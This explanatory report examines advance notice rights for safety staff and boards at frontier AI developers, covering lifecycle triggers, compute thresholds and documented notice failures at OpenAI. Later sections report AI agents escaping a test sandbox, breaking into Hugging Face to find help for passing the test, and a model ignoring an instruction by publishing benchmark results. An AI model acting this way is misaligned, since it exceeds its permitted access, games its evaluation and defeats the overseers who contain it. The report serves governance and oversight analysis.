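# Advance notice rights for AI safety staff over frontier training and release decisions

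## What an advance notice right is and which decisions it covers

An advance notice right entitles its holder to learn of a decision before it takes effect, but not to delay or forbid it. Some safety staff at frontier AI developers have this right or something close to it. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) uses "frontier developer" to mean an organisation that builds highly capable general-purpose models at or beyond the level of the most advanced ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Safety staff are the employees whose job is to assess or reduce the models' risks. They most need notice of training runs, the use of a model inside the company, and releases to anyone outside the company.

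An advance notice right is weak, and its value depends on what a person can do with the knowledge, such as running another test, writing an objection or going to the board. Someone who learns of a launch from the news is too late to do any of these.

### A ladder of rights over a decision

Suppose a company plans to release a new model to the public on 20 June, and Ana leads the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities. Her position could be any of the following, from weakest to strongest.

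| Right | What Ana has |
|---|---|
| Notice after the fact | An email on 21 June telling her that the model went live the day before. |
| Advance notice | An email on 2 June with the date, the version of the model and the intended users. The launch goes ahead whatever she thinks of it. |
| Consultation | The same email, with a request for her views by 9 June. The head of product must read them before confirming the date. |
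| Required sign-off | A form without which the launch cannot proceed. She certifies that her team ran a list of agreed tests, and may refuse only if some are missing. |
| Power to delay | Authority to hold the launch for up to 14 days, after which it goes ahead unless the chief executive cancels it. |
| Veto | Authority to stop the launch outright, which nobody in the company can overrule. |

Advance notice of a launch can come after the decision to launch. If the executives settled on the launch in April, the email of 2 June still precedes it, but Ana would be arguing against a plan with contracts and a marketing budget behind it. Proper consultation has to come earlier, since asking for views makes sense only while the question is open.

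A power to delay and a veto are formally much stronger than a right to notice, but neither works without notice. Ana can't veto a launch she doesn't know about. Required sign-off is different because the launch cannot proceed until the form reaches her, so people more or less have to tell her, provided everyone agrees that the event counts as a launch.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who can halt a frontier system, argues that real control requires more than warning, auditing and recommending. Under its definition, somebody must be able to prevent or interrupt an action while doing so can still change the outcome. Early knowledge is therefore a necessary part of control, and it is the only part that an advance notice right supplies.

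### The life of a frontier model

At the planning stage, a model is an entry in a budget for compute, meaning specialised chips and the hours on them. Senior research leaders usually decide how to allocate it. In a 2025 Core Memory podcast interview, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that he and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects every one to two months, rank them and allocate compute to match. Chen added that exploratory research takes more compute than training the final model. A notice right that covered only named products would therefore miss much of OpenAI's compute use.

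Safety staff also have a stake in these budgets. In 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which was researching how to control superhuman AI, 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team got far less, through a regular budget that the company reassessed every quarter. Leaders can redo a ranking at the next review, but chip contracts bind them for longer. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate of up to $517 billion for the compute agreements that Anthropic alone entered in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which run for years.

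Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Senior leadership approves the run for a flagship model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the stated aims were better security and better alignment, meaning a closer match between the model's behaviour and human intentions. Once a run starts, the developer cannot recover the compute it has used. The run also creates the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which can then be stolen.

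Reinforcement learning comes next, in which developers reward the model for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. This stage has no single start, because developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, and team leads probably launch most of the rounds without asking an executive. If a round goes badly, the team can return to an earlier saved copy of the model, but this doesn't undo what the model did in the meantime. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and another AI company, Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI afterwards described a two-week pause in training, so a company can stop training that has already begun.

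Testing overlaps with all of these stages. Safety staff run many of the tests, so they are more likely to know about a model at this point than earlier, though project leads normally set the schedule. Most of what happens in testing is easy to reverse because the model has not been released. But KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases, all disclosed in 2026, in which models from Google, Meta and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests.

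Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff or systems for real work, before or without public release. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) prefer a definition based on the model's task. They count any model that does privileged work such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. This matters for advance notice because a developer can give a model already on sale a new and riskier job inside the company without a new launch.

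Outsiders mostly don't know who approves internal use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they know far less about how developers make these decisions than about external releases, and cites researchers who suspect that developers may largely lack internal rules for them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use also lacks the visible signals of a public launch.

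Anthropic introduced one such gate, a 24-hour review of the model's alignment, before the wider internal use of its model Mythos Preview as an agent. The review has its own section in the model's system card, the document that sets out its tests and risks. The most worrying behaviour nonetheless appeared only later, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A developer can easily switch a model off at that point, but undoing its work may be much harder because it may already have written code or data for its successor. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could poison that data.

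A limited release gives a single partner or a restricted group access to the model. Executives and product leaders normally decide on it, often after some form of safety review, and they can withdraw access as long as the model runs on the company's own servers. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over concerns its own researchers had raised.

General release makes the model available to everyone, and the chief executive usually approves it. A company can still withdraw a model that it hosts itself, though it would lose some customers and revenue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that open weights, which anyone can download, cannot be recalled.

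General release gets most of the public attention, and the best-known failure of notice happened at this stage, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 without telling its board in advance. But Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier ones include which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. A right that starts at release would come too late for most of these decisions. Amodei seems to accept this. The legislation he has proposed, as Mathur summarises it in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, would have companies assess the risks before training or internal deployment begins, and would let regulators block either.

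### Who receives the notice

Discussions of who knew what at an AI company often confuse four groups of people. Safety staff work on the models or their risks day to day. Executives responsible for safety attend the meetings where the company makes decisions. The board of directors supervises the executives, and some companies have an additional body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Outside evaluators work for other organisations and see only what their agreements allow.

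The Three Lines Model, from corporate risk management, helps explain why these people know different things. As Schuett describes it, the first line provides the product and has ultimate responsibility for managing its risks. Specialists in the second line support, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of senior management and reports to the board. External auditors and supervisors are more independent still. Most safety staff would fall in the second line, although those who build safeguards into the model arguably belong to the first. People in more independent roles probably hear less of the daily talk about what the company is about to do.

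Evidence about one kind of recipient is therefore only indirect evidence about another. Safety staff who spent weeks testing a model very likely knew about its launch beforehand, even if the board did not. When a senior safety executive sits on a review committee, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the researchers below may still not be told what it learns. The halted rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that some OpenAI researchers knew enough to object before the rollout was complete, but it does not show whether anyone had told them before it started.

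Outside evaluators are the most confusing case, because companies now compare their access to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for embedded evaluators with "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture.

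Anthropic's risk staff presumably see about as much, but that doesn't mean anyone tells either group when a run is about to begin. People with access to a system can look things up, but they have to know there is something to look for.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026 and gives each the access its evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi judges that this falls short of employee-level access. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, so it may have no evaluators there when a later training run starts.

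### When notice counts as reliable

The central question is whether safety staff at a frontier developer can count on being told about training runs, internal deployments and releases before they happen. Staff can rely on notice only if it is accurate, covers nearly every relevant decision, arrives early enough to be useful, and comes even when leaders would rather not give it.

A trigger event is one for which the rules require the developer to give notice. Coverage is the share of trigger events for which notice arrived in advance. It depends on which events count as triggers, so a company that counts only public launches could report perfect coverage while telling its staff nothing about internal deployments.

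Lead time runs from when notice arrives to when the decision takes effect. How much is enough depends on what the recipient has to do. If Ana's team needs ten days for a test and the board needs five to convene, a week's notice is too short, even though it is advance notice in the strict sense. The time needed is also hard to estimate beforehand. In the OpenAI incident, Rosenbacke and colleagues report, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but its wider significance became clear only in an audit two months later, even though the company had full access to its own systems. One case doesn't set a general standard, but it is a reason not to assume that a few days will be enough.

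An accurate notice correctly states which model is involved, what it will be used for, which safeguards will apply, and the date. An email announcing a "minor update" when the company is about to give its research staff a much stronger model would be useless even if it arrived on time. A notice can also become false if plans change after it is sent. Staff who had heard in October that Anthropic's pretraining would start in November would have needed a correction when the company delayed it. They may need another, because WPXI reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

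The hardest test for an advance notice right is probably whether staff still get notice when leaders would rather not give it, and a good overall record can hide a failure. Suppose a developer makes 100 decisions in a year that require notice, and its leaders would rather keep ten of them quiet. Staff get advance notice of 88 of the other 90, but only two of those ten. Coverage is 90% overall but 20% for the decisions most likely to provoke an objection.

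Leaders can have decent reasons for silence. Charnock and colleagues observe that news of a new pretraining run, well before release, is sensitive business information that competitors would like to have. Stix and colleagues expect the race between companies to strengthen the incentive for secrecy. A stock market listing gives investors an interest in such news too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month among the risk factors in its October share prospectus, five weeks before Amodei's essay, and that nobody outside the company ever saw the original date. Leaders can also have less respectable motives, such as wanting to avoid an argument with the safety team. The effect on Ana is the same whatever the motive. A developer's record on ordinary launches cannot settle how it behaves when its leaders have a reason to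 keep quiet, and cases that could seldom become public unless somebody involved later talks.

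## When boards and safety staff were told late or not at all

Most of what outsiders know about failures to give notice at frontier developers concerns OpenAI, because it comes from the accounts of people involved there. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned within days. Former directors and executives later gave their versions to journalists. In the spring of 2026, several of them also had to testify in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder, had brought over the company's turn towards profit.

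The failures are of four kinds, and a single episode can involve more than one of them.

| Kind of failure | What happens | Clearest case |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nobody has a duty to give notice, and nobody gives it. | The launch of ChatGPT |
| Rule bypassed | A duty or a required review exists, but people go ahead without it. | The test of GPT-4 in India |
| Inaccurate notice | Word arrives, but it is wrong about something important. | Statements about the safety reviews of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo |
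| Notice too late to use | Word arrives before the event, but leaves too little time to act on it. | The safety testing of GPT-4o |

### ChatGPT and the board

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and Helen Toner, then a director, has described its purpose as keeping the public mission ahead of profits and investors' interests. The board therefore had a strong claim to hear about an important product before the public did. In May 2024 Toner said on the TED AI Show podcast that the board "was not informed in advance" and learned of the launch on Twitter (transcript in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*). Altman sat on the board himself, so the directors who weren't told were those from outside the company.

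Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's board by 2024, replied in a statement that the podcast's host read out. He pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had found that the old board did not dismiss Altman over product safety, security or the pace of development. He added that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. These points concern the dismissal in 2023, while Toner's claim was about what the directors knew a year earlier. Transformer notes that Taylor did not address Toner's specific claims.

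Toner gave the same account in a video deposition that the jury saw in May 2026. The Daily Journal quotes her as saying she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things". A second former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Zilis works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony in his lawsuit should carry somewhat less weight. But it matches what Toner had said publicly two years before the trial.

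Altman also testified, and Musk's lawyer pressed him on former directors' accusations of dishonesty. Altman mostly asked to be shown the specific testimony or said he was not aware of the accusations (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Neither reply addresses the substance of the accusations. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU, *Live updates*). Those claims were about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle what the directors knew in November 2022.

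Toner does not say that anyone broke a written rule about launches, and there may not have been one. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and it ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which outside developers could already use. Someone could have decided in good faith that a new chat interface for an existing model did not need to be reported to the board. Fortune (2024) credits the launch with sparking the generative AI frenzy, so that decision would have underestimated its importance, but the mistake would have been easy to make. A notice right that covered only new models might not have applied to ChatGPT.

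The dispute is entirely about directors. Neither Toner's evidence nor Zilis's bears on whether OpenAI's safety staff knew about the launch.

### GPT-4 and the joint safety board

By the time of GPT-4, OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had set up a joint safety board that was supposed to review AI systems before release. The board should have received notice almost automatically, because it had to know about a model to review it. Reporting by Keach Hagey in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 and by The New Yorker in 2026 describes how people bypassed the board or misreported its decisions.

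In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to the summary of Hagey's account in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. In one respect this false notice was worse than none, because directors who hear that reviewers are satisfied have less reason to ask questions than directors who hear nothing. Toner also said on the podcast that Altman had, on several occasions, given the board wrong information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell whether those processes worked.

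Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India before the model's public release, without the joint board's approval. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* reports that an independent director of OpenAI learned of the test from an employee, after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it. The Indian outlet Madhyamam, drawing on The New Yorker, names the director as Tasha McCauley and adds that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

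Microsoft at first denied to The New York Times that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, and did not confirm it until after The New Yorker published its investigation. That confirmation makes the test one of the best-established facts in the record, but it also shows how long a company's denial can stand when the people who know it is false have no way to prove it.

It is less clear what OpenAI's leaders knew at the time. Madhyamam writes that they did not hear of the deployment when it happened. If so, Altman may have been told late himself, and the complaint against him is only that he said nothing about it at the board meeting. But thezvi, drawing on Hagey's article, writes in *OpenAI #12* that Altman allowed the deployment, which would make him part of the breach. Either way, Microsoft went ahead without the required approval, and McCauley found out only because one employee happened to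 speak up.

The test was a release as the term is used here, because it gave people outside the developer access to the model. But a partner company ran it, so a duty that bound only OpenAI's own managers might not have covered it. Late notice also could not have undone all of the test's effects. The India version was an early form of Sydney, the chatbot persona that Microsoft later made notorious, and thezvi argues that material from the experiment entered the training data of other models.

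The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later variant, was about whether the model needed a review at all. Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need the joint board's review. The company's top lawyer denied saying this. thezvi reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, collected examples of this sort before Altman's dismissal, and that screenshots from Murati's Slack account supported most of them. The Decoder instead reports that Altman gave the board incorrect information at the time of the Turbo launch, but Murati's evidence fits thezvi's version. In her 2026 deposition, she said Altman had told her that lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some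 Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026).

Murati knew that the model existed and that a launch was coming, but she lacked an accurate account of the procedure. The members of the joint board risked getting no notice at all, because without their review they would have had no occasion to hear about the model.

Even thezvi, who thinks the board was right to dismiss Altman, says the decision to skip the review was "not crazy". A faster variant of a model that has already passed may not need a second full review. But someone has to decide which changes are small, and that person can avoid giving notice by calling a change small, without openly breaking a rule. Falsely reporting legal advice is a particularly effective way to do this, because it ends the discussion before anyone has to defend the decision on its merits.

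The same difficulty arose in April 2025, without any suggestion of deceit, when security researchers raised concerns about OpenAI's GPT-4.1. CyberScoop reports that under a policy OpenAI had revised less than a month earlier, testing focused on deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold existing safeguards did not address. OpenAI might therefore treat the model as routine under its own rules, even though people outside the company had reason to care about it.

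### GPT-4o and the shrinking test period

In all the cases so far, directors and executives lacked information. With GPT-4o, in May 2024, the problem affected safety staff. By then, OpenAI had publicly committed to testing its models before release and had a preparedness team that tested them for catastrophic risks. According to a Washington Post story carried by the Sun Journal, the company invited employees to a launch party before that testing had begun, and the team then had to fit the tests into about a week.

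OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A company representative said that the preparedness team had the full support of top executives and that a week had been enough to complete the tests, even if the timing was tight. The team had anticipated the problem and agreed with senior leaders in April that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of the model that the team had already tested.

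If so, the preparedness team knew about the launch some weeks ahead and used that knowledge to negotiate a fallback. Advance notice therefore helped the team, even though it had no power to delay the launch. But the team did not have the finished model. Testers' useful lead time starts when they receive the model, so telling them the launch date earlier doesn't lengthen it.

The party invitations also gave advance notice, but only after the decision had been made. A tester who reads one can reasonably conclude that only a disastrous result would change the date. Nobody concealed anything, and the tests may have been complete, but the order of events put pressure on testers to find nothing.

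A year later the period was reportedly even shorter. The Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given the internal teams that evaluate new models only a few days for safety checks. OpenAI was then about to release o3, its next major model, according to Storyboard18. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some researchers also said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI attributed the shorter periods to more efficient testing, much of it automated.

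That answer may be partly right. An automated test that runs overnight can replace weeks of manual work, and the number of days alone does not show how much a team examined. But a short test period limits how the team can respond to a surprising result. If a model does something odd on the second day of a four-day period, the team has two days to work out why, write it up and persuade someone to postpone, and automation speeds up only part of this. OpenAI had shown o3 to the public the previous December, so the launch was no secret. The failure, if the eight sources are right, was that testers had too little time with the model being released.

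### Cases in which people knew in time

GPT-4 is also the best-documented example of early access. OpenAI gave about 50 outside academics and experts six months to try to break the model, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s red team* (2023). One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, used it to suggest a new nerve agent. Whatever else went wrong with GPT-4, these testers had time to find and report something alarming before the public could use the model.

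Testers' opinions of the exercise differ. In Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan Labenz, an AI entrepreneur who took part, remembers only about 30 participants, half of them engaged, and says he thought the project was not up to par. Most of the OpenAI testers who spoke to Sherwood News found the process robust and well thought out. Labenz was worried enough to approach one of OpenAI's directors, who had not yet tried the model. An outside volunteer thus knew more about GPT-4's behaviour than a member of the board, which had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive.

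The clearest recent success is GPT-6.1 Astra, whose rollout OpenAI halted after its own researchers raised concerns. In October 2026 Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI vice-president, told a committee of British MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not progressed enough on alignment, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. He had good reason to present the episode well, since the MPs were questioning him about safety, but abandoning a flagship release costs a lot of money. The findings evidently came in time to stop the release, whether or not anyone had promised the testers notice.

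Staff at the leading companies also seem to know a fair amount about unreleased models. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI fear their companies' unreleased models are too unsafe to release. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, some described tests in which keeping a system under control had been difficult or impossible. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

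This is encouraging, but less so than it first looks, because two dozen people are a small part of two large companies, and those who talk to reporters about secret models are likely to be those with access to them. They also know about these models late, when the models are already running. Anthropic's spokesperson also pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. An employee who hears about a release in good time may have heard nothing before colleagues began using the model for real work.

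There is very little evidence on whether boards and safety staff were told in advance about internal use. In July 2026, the same week it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said that it had pulled back an unreleased model over safety concerns. Among other things, the model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and posted them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. OpenAI noticed the problem and reacted, but that doesn't show that safety staff knew about the internal deployment before it went wrong.

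### How far the cases generalise

Every failure described here happened at OpenAI, but this doesn't show that other developers do better. More is known about OpenAI because its board fell out with its chief executive in public and its former leaders testified in a three-week trial. The witnesses also had their own reasons to talk. Toner was defending a dismissal that most of the staff had opposed, and Musk's side in the trial wanted to make Altman look untrustworthy. Still, three of the cases rest on more than press reports. Toner and Zilis testified about ChatGPT, Murati testified about the skipped safety review, and Microsoft confirmed the India test after first denying it.

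Failures also become public more often than successes, because a safety team that hears of a launch three weeks ahead and runs its tests is rarely news. Six known failures would mean that notice worked 50% of the time if OpenAI had made 12 decisions that called for it, and 99% of the time if it had made 600. Outsiders don't know how many such decisions there were or how many failures have stayed hidden. The cases show that notice can fail in several ways at a leading developer, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

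These cases also provide less evidence about safety staff than the amount of coverage suggests. The directors were left uninformed about ChatGPT and the India test and were misled about the GPT-4 enhancements. Murati was an executive. Only the GPT-4o and o3 cases concern the people who do the testing, and they knew that a launch was coming. None of the cases involves a safety team that learned of a major release from the news. For public releases, then, the documented problem for safety staff is a lack of time, while directors lacked information.

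All of the failures concern releases. The record contains no case of safety staff complaining that a pretraining run had begun without their knowledge. Perhaps this never happens, since such runs are enormous and many people work on them. It may also happen without being reported. Unlike a product launch, the start of a training run usually has no public date to compare with internal emails, so a researcher who learned of one a month late would have little evidence to show a journalist.

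## Which events set off notice, and how much warning they give

Whoever drafts a notice right has to choose the event that triggers it. The main candidates, roughly in chronological order, are a request for compute, the start of pretraining, the crossing of a compute threshold, a large reinforcement learning run, a finding about what the model can do, the model's first internal deployment, and the first access for anyone outside the company. The early events give safety staff plenty of time but no model to test yet, while by the late ones the model is finished and may already have done whatever they would have worried about.

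### Compute requests and the start of pretraining

Training a large model requires chips, so notice of every compute request would cover almost everything, including research that never becomes a product. It would also overwhelm the people who receive it. Ana, the head of testing in the earlier example, would presumably care about only a few of the 300 or so projects that OpenAI's leaders rank. A minimum size would reduce the number of notices, but a team could then split its project into smaller requests. It could also use a general allocation from months before and make no new request.

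The developer would also need to know what its compute is for, and Anthropic has begun to measure this. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that in one week of July 2026, 6% of the company's compute for AI research and development went to safety work. This measurement comes too late to give advance notice, but a company that can sort past compute by purpose could probably sort requests for compute the same way. However, AI agents now direct part of this compute. By Anthropic's own index, its model Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development. A rule requiring researchers to fill in a form before every large job might not cover jobs that agents start.

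The start of pretraining is a much clearer trigger, because flagship runs are few and senior leaders approve them. But notice on the first day is too late for anyone who objects to the run itself, so the duty to give notice would have to apply when the run is approved, or some weeks before it starts.

A bigger gap is that developers can produce a better model without a new pretraining run. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, is Fable 5.0 with more training and not a new base model. If he is right, Fable 5.2 would not have set off a notice. A developer that wanted to avoid giving notice could describe a new run as the continuation of an old one, and that would often be partly true.

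### The compute threshold

A compute threshold sets off notice when training a model takes more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. The usual figure is 10^26, which California's frontier AI law also uses. A threshold is appealing because the developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and because nobody has to agree first on how dangerous the model is.

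Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 showed how much this threshold can miss. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published data on its models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many of them far fewer, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the same day that these included models that had advanced the frontier, the site reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. backslashN adds that McCandlish said the compute figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not reach it by leaving out later stages of training.

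Under a right with a trigger at 10^26, Ana would therefore have received no notice of most of that year's Claude releases, even if nobody had tried to evade it. McCandlish says much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, which let a developer build a stronger model with the same compute or less.

The disclosure covers most of the released models, but not all. Nesov points out that, consistent with the disclosure, Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations. If so, the threshold would still work for the models that matter most. The disclosure also does not show how much compute other developers use. McCandlish says he does not know their figures but believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do.

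Since June 2026 Anthropic has suggested a regulatory threshold of 10^25 operations, down from 10^26. A notice right could use the same figure to cover more models, but as algorithms improve, capable models would presumably need less compute and fall below this threshold too.

A developer can also get around a threshold by splitting a run. Suppose it trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, saves the result, and later trains the saved model with another 9 × 10^25. Each run stays below a threshold of 10^26, but the model has received 1.8 × 10^26. California's law avoids this by counting later fine-tuning and modifications toward the compute total, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

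The amount of warning also depends on whether the rule counts planned or completed operations. If a developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations but gives notice only after completing 10^26, five sixths of the run is already over. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that the Californian law applies to anyone who has "initiated the training" of such a model, so a developer can fall under it before finishing a run.

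### Reinforcement learning runs and capability findings

Kaplan mainly discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning begins (lower is better). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies use it to agree on common limits. Kaplan objects, among other things, that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable while its pretraining loss stays the same.

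IT之家 gives his figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic uses internally. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. The next model, o3, had almost the same loss, 0.902, and scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A trigger based on pretraining progress would have set off notice for GPT-4.5 but not for o3, the stronger model. Scores for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also rose, from 130 to 140, with nearly identical losses.

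A notice right therefore needs some trigger for reinforcement learning. A rule could cover any run above a certain size, but developers could stay under the threshold by keeping each round of training small. Developers do seem able to identify at least their biggest runs in advance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that, after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said its "largest planned frontier RL run" remained on hold while it did smaller-scale training. If a company can put a planned run on hold, it can also tell its safety staff about the run beforehand.

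A capability finding is a test result showing that a model can do something dangerous. It makes a good trigger because it doesn't depend on how the developer built the model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, the level at which its safety framework requires the strictest precautions. OpenAI then extended a requirement for close monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. The same finding could also have triggered notice to everyone who works on safety.

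But a finding comes only after somebody has trained the model and run the right test. A developer can delay notice by delaying the test, or by calling the result preliminary for as long as it likes. The people who run the test know the result before any notice reaches them, so this trigger mainly helps safety staff on other teams.

### Why notice before release can come too late

A release is the easiest trigger to check because it usually has a public date. If the rule counts any access outside the company as a release, it also covers quiet tests by a partner, such as Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. The obvious way to avoid the trigger is to call a new model a variant of an old one, and a similar argument arose over GPT-4 Turbo. A release trigger would not have helped in the most serious incident of 2026, even if nobody had evaded it.

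In July of that year, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' true abilities, and that it ran the models in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the internet. The models, working as agents, escaped through a flaw in Artifactory, a program for fetching software packages. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for information that would help them pass the test.

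ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* cites the evaluator METR's finding that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated communicated with each other, and that 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, the agents did much of the work within 13 hours. Metz's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* reports that on 16 July Hugging Face reported an intrusion, and on 21 July OpenAI explained that its models were behind it.

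One of the models involved in the break-in was GPT-5.6 Sol, but an unreleased research model carried out most of it. ITPro reports that OpenAI did not intend to release that model. If so, a duty to give notice before release would never have applied to it. But according to Transformer, OpenAI had called it a "pre-release model" in July, which suggests that it might have been released eventually. Notice would then have been due, but only after the break-in.

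A threshold of 10^26 operations might not have helped either. McCandlish says reliance on this figure left the incident outside regulation, but Transformer says the reason is that the state laws define a reportable incident too narrowly.

Requiring notice before first internal deployment would also leave a gap here. The rule might not cover what happened in July, because OpenAI describes it as routine testing, which does not count as real work. A developer could keep a model in "evaluation" or a "pilot" for months while it runs code and uses tools every day. The rule would also miss a model's return to use. The model that had posted its benchmark results on GitHub later went back into internal use with better safeguards. Since this was not its first deployment, the rule wouldn't have required notice, although safety staff would surely have wanted to know.

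OpenAI's later monitoring rule suggests a better way to define the event. Help Net Security reports that the rule applies to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. Coverage depends on what the model can do and what it can access, so it doesn't matter whether the company calls the activity training, testing or deployment. A similar notice trigger would have covered the July evaluation.

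Still, earlier notice might not have prevented the break-in. Some OpenAI staff knew about the evaluation because they were running it, and others had noticed unauthorised traffic in May. Metz and Stone report that OpenAI concedes early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The incident is strong evidence that notice before release can come too late, but much weaker evidence that earlier notice would have been enough.

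### How long a training run lasts

If safety staff hear about a pretraining run on the day it starts, they have until the end of the run before there is a finished base model for anyone to use. The length of the run follows from a simple formula:

time = operations / (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

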